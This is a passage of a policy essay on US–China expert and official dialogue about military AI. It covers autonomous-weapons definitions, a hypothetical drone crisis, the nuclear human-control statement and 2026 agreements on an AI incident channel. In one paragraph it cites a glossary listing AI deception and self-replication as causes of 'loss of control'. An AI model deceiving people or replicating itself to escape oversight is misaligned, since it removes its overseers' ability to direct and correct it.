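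The entries on autonomous weapons systems show why the exercise was worthwhile. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), the American half, takes its definition from a Pentagon directive. That definition covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", including weapons that an operator can override.

CISS took its entry from a 2022 Chinese government paper, which divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has at least five traits: it is lethal, it acts without human control throughout its mission, nobody can stop it once it starts, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways people cannot predict. An acceptable weapon always remains under human control, allows a person to intervene at any time, and complies with the law of war.

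A drone might circle a battlefield, pick out tanks and attack them while an operator watches and can call it back. It would be an autonomous weapon under the American definition. It would not count as unacceptable under the Chinese one, because the operator can stop it. If the operator couldn't stop it but it still attacked only tanks, it would fit neither Chinese category, since it would lack the human control required of acceptable weapons without being indiscriminate enough to count as unacceptable.

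A Chinese promise to ban unacceptable autonomous weapons would therefore constrain China very little, because few armies want a weapon that they can't stop, predict or aim. An American who understood "autonomous weapons" in the Pentagon's much broader sense might think that China had offered far more. The Pentagon doesn't ban the weapons its definition covers. It requires only that designs allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and "appropriate" is the same flexible word that the 2020 essays used.

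More recently the teams have worked on "loss of control". The American glossary defines it as a situation in which people cannot direct or oversee an AI system, and lists deception and self-replication by the system among the possible causes. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) reports that Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of the term, and the paper therefore works from the ordinary meaning of "control". The two approaches may differ partly because the teams have different expectations of AI. At the webinar, Hass described his Chinese colleagues as more skeptical that AI would soon match the full range of human abilities, but Xiao replied that Chinese experts argue fiercely about this among themselves.

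### Sisson's model of an AI-powered crisis

Agreed meanings would help two governments talk during a crisis. Melanie Sisson, another member of the American team, proposed a model of how such a crisis might begin, and Kahl, Sun and Xiao wrote replies. Brookings published all four pieces as *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. They date from the second half of 2025, since Xiao refers to the White House's AI Action Plan of that July, and CISS posted Xiao's reply (2025) on November 18.

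Sisson divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases. In a hypothetical example, one country's armed drone is patrolling disputed waters near another country.

1. Initiation: sunlight flashes off a fishing boat, and the drone's AI system takes it for a missile launch. Sisson would class this as a technical failure, specifically a signal distorted by the natural world. The AI model itself might also contain an error, which engineers may or may not be able to identify. Alternatively, a crisis can begin when someone uses an AI-enabled system to disrupt or destroy something, on purpose, by accident or without authority.
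2. Action: the drone fires on the boat.
3. Effect: the boat sinks and six people die.
4. Response: the second country sees that its neighbor's weapon has killed its citizens, and cannot tell a fault from an order. It sends its own AI-enabled aircraft to drive the patrol away. If one of these also makes a mistake, the sequence starts again with more weapons in the area.

Sisson uses "governance" to mean measures that make such a crisis less likely, and "preparedness" to mean measures that reduce the harm if one happens. In the invented case, a rule requiring a person to approve each shot would be governance, and a plan for rescuing fishermen would be preparedness.

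Two governments can't regulate every possible failure at once, so they need to decide which to address first. Sisson offers three ways of ranking them. One is to multiply the probability of each kind of crisis by its seriousness, but there is no accepted way to estimate the probability. Another is to count the scenarios in which each type of system, such as surveillance or command and control, could cause a crisis, but this would leave out scenarios nobody had foreseen. The third is to start with the technologies closest to military use, but the governments would then have to rely on forecasts of product development and keep revising them.

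Sisson sees no reason to expect any of these methods to work better than the others, but she doesn't accept that uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing. Policymakers still need somewhere to start. Sun reasonably suggested dealing first with the technologies closest to use, while watching the less mature ones in case one advances suddenly.

Sun's more important criticism concerned human control. He wrote that in many systems that supposedly keep a person in charge, the person's role amounts to "formal approval or symbolic oversight". He wanted countries to be able to show that the control is real. Allen's plan for faster decisions had the same problem. In the hypothetical incident, a rule requiring human approval might not have prevented any deaths if the officer had three seconds to decide and a screen that read "missile launch".

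Kahl accepted the model but doubted that governments could easily check whether a rival was obeying any rules based on it. Arms control is hardest when military and civilian technology look alike, and the same AI software can run in both military and civilian networks. Even within an armed force, an observer can hardly tell a drone that uses AI from one that does not. Satellites can photograph missile silos but not software, so inspectors would have to look inside the systems, which could expose the systems' weaknesses to the country they are meant to deter. Kahl therefore preferred steps that are useful without verification, such as exchanging information about safety practices.

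Xiao focused less on ranking failures than on the rivalry between the two countries, which she described as a security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz introduced in 1950. Each country arms to protect itself, the other sees a threat and arms in turn, and both end up less safe. She argued that rebuilding basic trust was the only way out and suggested that Sisson's statement that nobody could estimate the probability of a crisis touched on the same problem. This stretches Sisson's point, which was about missing evidence, since two close allies would have just as little data on how often military AI fails.

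Sisson replied that she had meant the model to give both countries a structure for discussion that they could use "when the time is right", not to predict anything. She wanted it to be more specific than vague principles but less technical than engineering detail.

Xiao insists on trust, but trust between Washington and Beijing may not return for a long time. Edelman takes the opposite view, that the dialogue rests on mutual interest, because both countries fear an accidental war whether or not they trust each other. The history of the meetings mostly supports Edelman. The teams kept meeting even though relations worsened for much of the period, although Xiao said at the webinar that new sanctions made the talks more difficult.

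## Whether the dialogue influenced the two governments

The dialogue can influence the two governments only through officials. In principle, the experts agree on wording that both teams accept and describe it to officials in their own governments, who can then adopt it, rewrite it or deny knowing about it. Brookings said in its April 2024 statement that the teams had worked quietly partly so that the governments could "gain confidence in dealing directly with each other".

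The former officials on both teams still know people in government. CISS also does research for China's foreign, science and finance ministries, according to Xiao and colleagues, so its scholars have a ready way to pass on advice.

### The skeptics and Edelman's reply

When he interviewed Edelman for the Brookings podcast in July 2026, Hass said he had heard skepticism about Track II talks both in government and since leaving it. The skepticism is understandable, because the deniability that lets the experts speak freely also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials used anything they said.

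The participants' own claims provide little evidence of influence. Qi Haotian, a Peking University scholar on CISS's AI project team, wrote in the June 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues that Track II talks had already had "tangible policy impact", but gave no example. Qi then urged both countries to "break through bureaucratic barriers" so that the experts' findings would reach military decisionmakers, which suggests that many of those findings don't.

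In reply, Edelman accepted that Track II could never claim more access than official talks, and hoped only that it offered "better ideas than would otherwise be available". He compared it to a UN expert group on cybersecurity he had taken part in. Its members worked out common understandings, and governments could adopt some or none of them. The comparison is a little generous to Track II, because governments choose the experts in such UN groups and so have some stake in the result.

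His answer is reasonable, but it sets a low standard for success, since almost any serious group of experts can produce ideas that busy officials lack the time to develop. It also leaves open whether the officials then did anything differently, and Edelman did not give an example of that either.

### The nuclear statement

The best possible example of the dialogue's influence is the experts' agreement on nuclear weapons, which Brookings reported in April 2024. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*).

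The experts' agreement was public seven months before the leaders' statement, so the experts did not copy it from the summit. The timing alone does not show that the dialogue influenced the governments, because two groups can reach such an obvious conclusion separately. The wording is also too ordinary to show a common source.

The US government had also taken this position before Brookings reported the agreement. The Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States that year. Kahl was the Pentagon's policy chief at the time, so he may have brought the principle from the government into the dialogue.

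The new development in November 2024 was a joint statement with Xi. If the dialogue mattered, it was probably by making that statement easier to obtain. CISS might have advised the foreign ministry that China would give up nothing by accepting the principle. Or the Americans might have told the White House that well-connected Chinese experts had no objection, which would have made it less awkward to ask. Both are plausible, but confirming either would require an official who credited the talks, a draft that had passed between the experts and a ministry, or some sign that China changed its position after a briefing.

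Kahl, Sun, Xiao and Qi have all since discussed the leaders' statement in essays for Brookings or CISS without crediting the dialogue for it. They may be protecting a confidence, but if they believed they had helped bring about a nuclear understanding between two presidents, they would have good reason to mention it.

MacCarthy and Schonander offer a simpler explanation. Each government already thought the restraint was a good idea for its own reasons, and the two sides negotiated only when and where to announce it. This fits with how little the promise required of either leader, since neither wanted to let a machine start a nuclear war. Track II may still have made a small contribution, because somebody had to suggest that the leaders say it together. But the claim that the dialogue caused the statement rests on timing and plausibility.

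The statement also covers only the launch decision, and Qi points out that AI can enter a nuclear system at many other points. For example, a president might personally decide to launch after an AI system had wrongly reported incoming missiles. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic. He suggests breaking the process into steps, finding the risks at each one and agreeing on which uses are unacceptable. He also wants other nuclear powers to adopt the principle and names Britain, France and Russia, though Britain and France had already done so in 2022.

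### The official talks, 2023 to 2026

On November 15, 2023, Biden and Xi endorsed an official dialogue on AI. In April 2024, a few weeks before the first meeting, Brookings proposed that the two governments discuss how to prevent accidental military escalation, AI-assisted attacks on hospitals, dams and power grids, the development of dangerous pathogens, and deepfakes aimed at each other's politics.

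The meeting took place in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The conversation drifted into politics and trade. Hass called the attempt "shambolic" because diplomats had not prepared it, and the two sides arrived with different ideas about the agenda and what they might achieve. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the meeting focused on military uses of AI, while Sun lists its topics as technological risks, global governance and issues of mutual concern.

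The government talks in Geneva are evidence against the dialogue's influence. The experts had been meeting for more than four years, and one of their main achievements was learning what the other side meant and wanted. If officials had been drawing on that knowledge, they should at least have arrived with compatible agendas. The experts don't choose government delegations, so they weren't to blame for the mismatch, but it suggests that few of their lessons had reached the delegates.

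Sun wrote that the Geneva meeting made AI a "standing item" in official talks. But the governments did not hold another AI meeting for more than two years, which Xiao (2026) complained about in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

Trump and Xi agreed to resume the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported the Chinese foreign ministry's confirmation. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the change to April 7, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. This is a more convincing cause than the Track II talks, because those had continued throughout the two years without official talks. It also fits US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement after the summit that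 the purpose was to keep such models away from "nonstate actors".

The new talks began as part of trade negotiations. On September 20, Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer discussed setting up a formal AI dialogue with Chinese officials, according to *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit* (Mueller, 2026). *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described a first AI dialogue held under the two countries' trade consultations.

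Later that week, Xi visited Washington, and the governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed their statements about it side by side, and the wording was almost identical. The main difference was that the White House used "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese text still used "AI". This small discrepancy is a reason to be careful with American accounts of what Xi has accepted.

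Bessent gave more detail in a speech on November 10. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other directly of serious incidents. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership. A week after Bessent's speech, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

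### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

If accurate, this would be the closest the governments have come to the experts' agreement that AI-enabled weapons systems need human oversight. But Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which covers the Shenzhen meeting, does not mention military decisions or any agreement about them. In it, Xi calls for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". He had already stated this general principle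 in much the same words in a speech in Shanghai in July, and again at the White House in September, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). The evidence for a military agreement therefore depends on Bessent's account.

Bessent's wording also includes both "any" decision and "major" actions, which differ widely in scope. A drone's decision to fire on a fishing boat is a military decision, but few governments would call the shooting a major operation. Taken literally, "any" would rule out some weapons that the Pentagon's own directive permits, while "major" would allow those weapons but fail to cover the small incidents that the dialogue's members fear could start a crisis.

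By November 28, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The September announcements had also promised another round of the AI dialogue by the end of November. Neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's remarks mentions such a round. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

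### Members' proposals and government action

Members of the dialogue have made much more specific proposals than the governments have adopted. Kahl listed his proposals in his 2025 reply to Sisson, and Qi and Dong Ting, a fellow at CISS, published theirs in June 2026.

| Proposal | Closest official step | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice of military exercises that use AI (Kahl) | September 2026 agreement to speed up work on military crisis communications | Concerns communication in a crisis, not routine notice |
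| Exchange of testing principles for military AI (Kahl) | Planned exchange on testing advanced models before release | Concerns AI models in general |
| Pledge not to use AI to interfere with nuclear command (Kahl) | Biden-Xi statement of 2024 | Covers the decision to launch, not interference |
| Human approval for any use of weapons in peacetime encounters (Kahl) | Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting | Xinhua's account omits military decisions |
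| Narrow channel for checking AI anomalies (Qi) | Incident channel agreed in September 2026 | No public rules on staffing or response |
| A few hours to check suspected fakes before responding (Dong) | The same channel, if it covers faked media | No public definition of an incident |

Kahl's exchange of testing principles would cover documents and procedures but no code, so neither military would have to reveal how its software works. He also suggested protecting the official channels. A hotline is much less useful if the person answering can't tell whether the voice is human or AI-generated. Each government would promise not to use AI to imitate the other's messages, and they would agree on a way to confirm that a call or text was genuine.

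Qi's channel comes closest to what the governments have agreed, and Qi has thought harder about what it should do. Officials would use it only to find out whether a dangerous anomaly was real, local, faked or spreading. They would quickly exchange a few facts, such as when it happened, which sector it affected, how confident they were about who caused it and what they had done to contain it. They would leave arguments about blame for later. This is sensible, because a government will be slow to send a warning if it expects the warning to be treated as an admission of guilt.

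Dong was more concerned with fake videos that cause a diplomatic crisis before anyone has checked them. Dong wants the two governments to consult for a few hours before they respond politically to a suspected fake. The model is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after one of Khrushchev's messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken nearly twelve hours to receive and decode. By Dong's account, however, a proper forensic check takes days or weeks. A few hours would be enough to ask the other government whether a video was genuine, but the government that asked would then have to trust the answer.

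The incident channel is the strongest match in the table, but officials and experts probably both borrowed the idea from the Cold War hotline, which everyone involved knew about. Xiao proposed "AI emergency contact points" on September 3, and the governments announced the channel about three weeks later. Although the timing is suggestive, three weeks is a short time for an idea in an essay to reach a summit. People outside the dialogue had also made similar suggestions. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Paul Triolo, an industry analyst who has also written for AIET, on a possible "crisis management mechanism" in July.

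Washington did not follow another of Xiao's suggestions, that governments avoid new technology restrictions just before talks. The US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

### How much official talks should attempt

MacCarthy and Schonander would not want the governments to adopt most of the proposals in the table, at least for now. In their July 2026 article, published by Brookings, they argued that the official dialogue should be a regular exchange between technical experts from government agencies. Each country would explain how it tests models for a short list of dangers and how it reduces them. The list would start with cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and failures that could damage critical infrastructure.

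They said explicitly that the talks should not resemble arms control. Neither side would make its safety measures conditional on the other adopting them too, and the talks would not aim for a treaty "or even shared norms". Export controls, Chinese access to American models and China's preference for open-source models would stay off the agenda. They were arguing partly against Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wanted agreements to place some limits on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on America's.

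The main advantage of their approach is that it avoids the verification problem Kahl described. If neither country has promised anything, neither needs to inspect the other's software, and there is no bargain that one side's bad behavior could undo. A US agency that learns a better way to test a model can use it whatever China does. In response to what went wrong in Geneva, MacCarthy and Schonander also want both delegations to include senior officials and technical experts, so that each side has someone who can follow the discussion and someone with the authority to act on it.

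Its weakness is that it largely omits the subject for which Brookings and CISS created their dialogue. The two governments could share excellent methods for testing commercial models and still have no procedure for responding if one country's drone sinks the other's boat. The exchange also carries some risk, because a detailed account of how to test a model for cyberattack skills may reveal something about how to carry out the attacks.

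The disagreement is partly about what should come first. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that the agenda might include red lines after the two sides have rebuilt some trust, and they suggest that governments could contact each other about urgent developments outside scheduled meetings. They also see the Biden-Xi nuclear statement as a possible model, because it was a shared declaration rather than a bargain. Sun, on the Chinese side, takes a similar position. He would have the governments extend the principles they already share on military AI before "rushing into substantive military dialogues", and he sees more room for cooperation on civilian risks.

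For now, the official talks look more like MacCarthy and Schonander's plan than Kahl's, with an exchange of testing methods and few binding commitments. That doesn't mean officials took the idea from them, since Bessent was already talking about "best practices" in May. The governments have departed from the plan by placing AI talks within their trade negotiations, where it will be difficult to exclude chips and export controls. They have also gone beyond it with the incident channel and, if Bessent is right, with an understanding about military decisions. The channel is worth having even without trust or a wider agreement, but the governments need to settle who answers it before the first serious incident.
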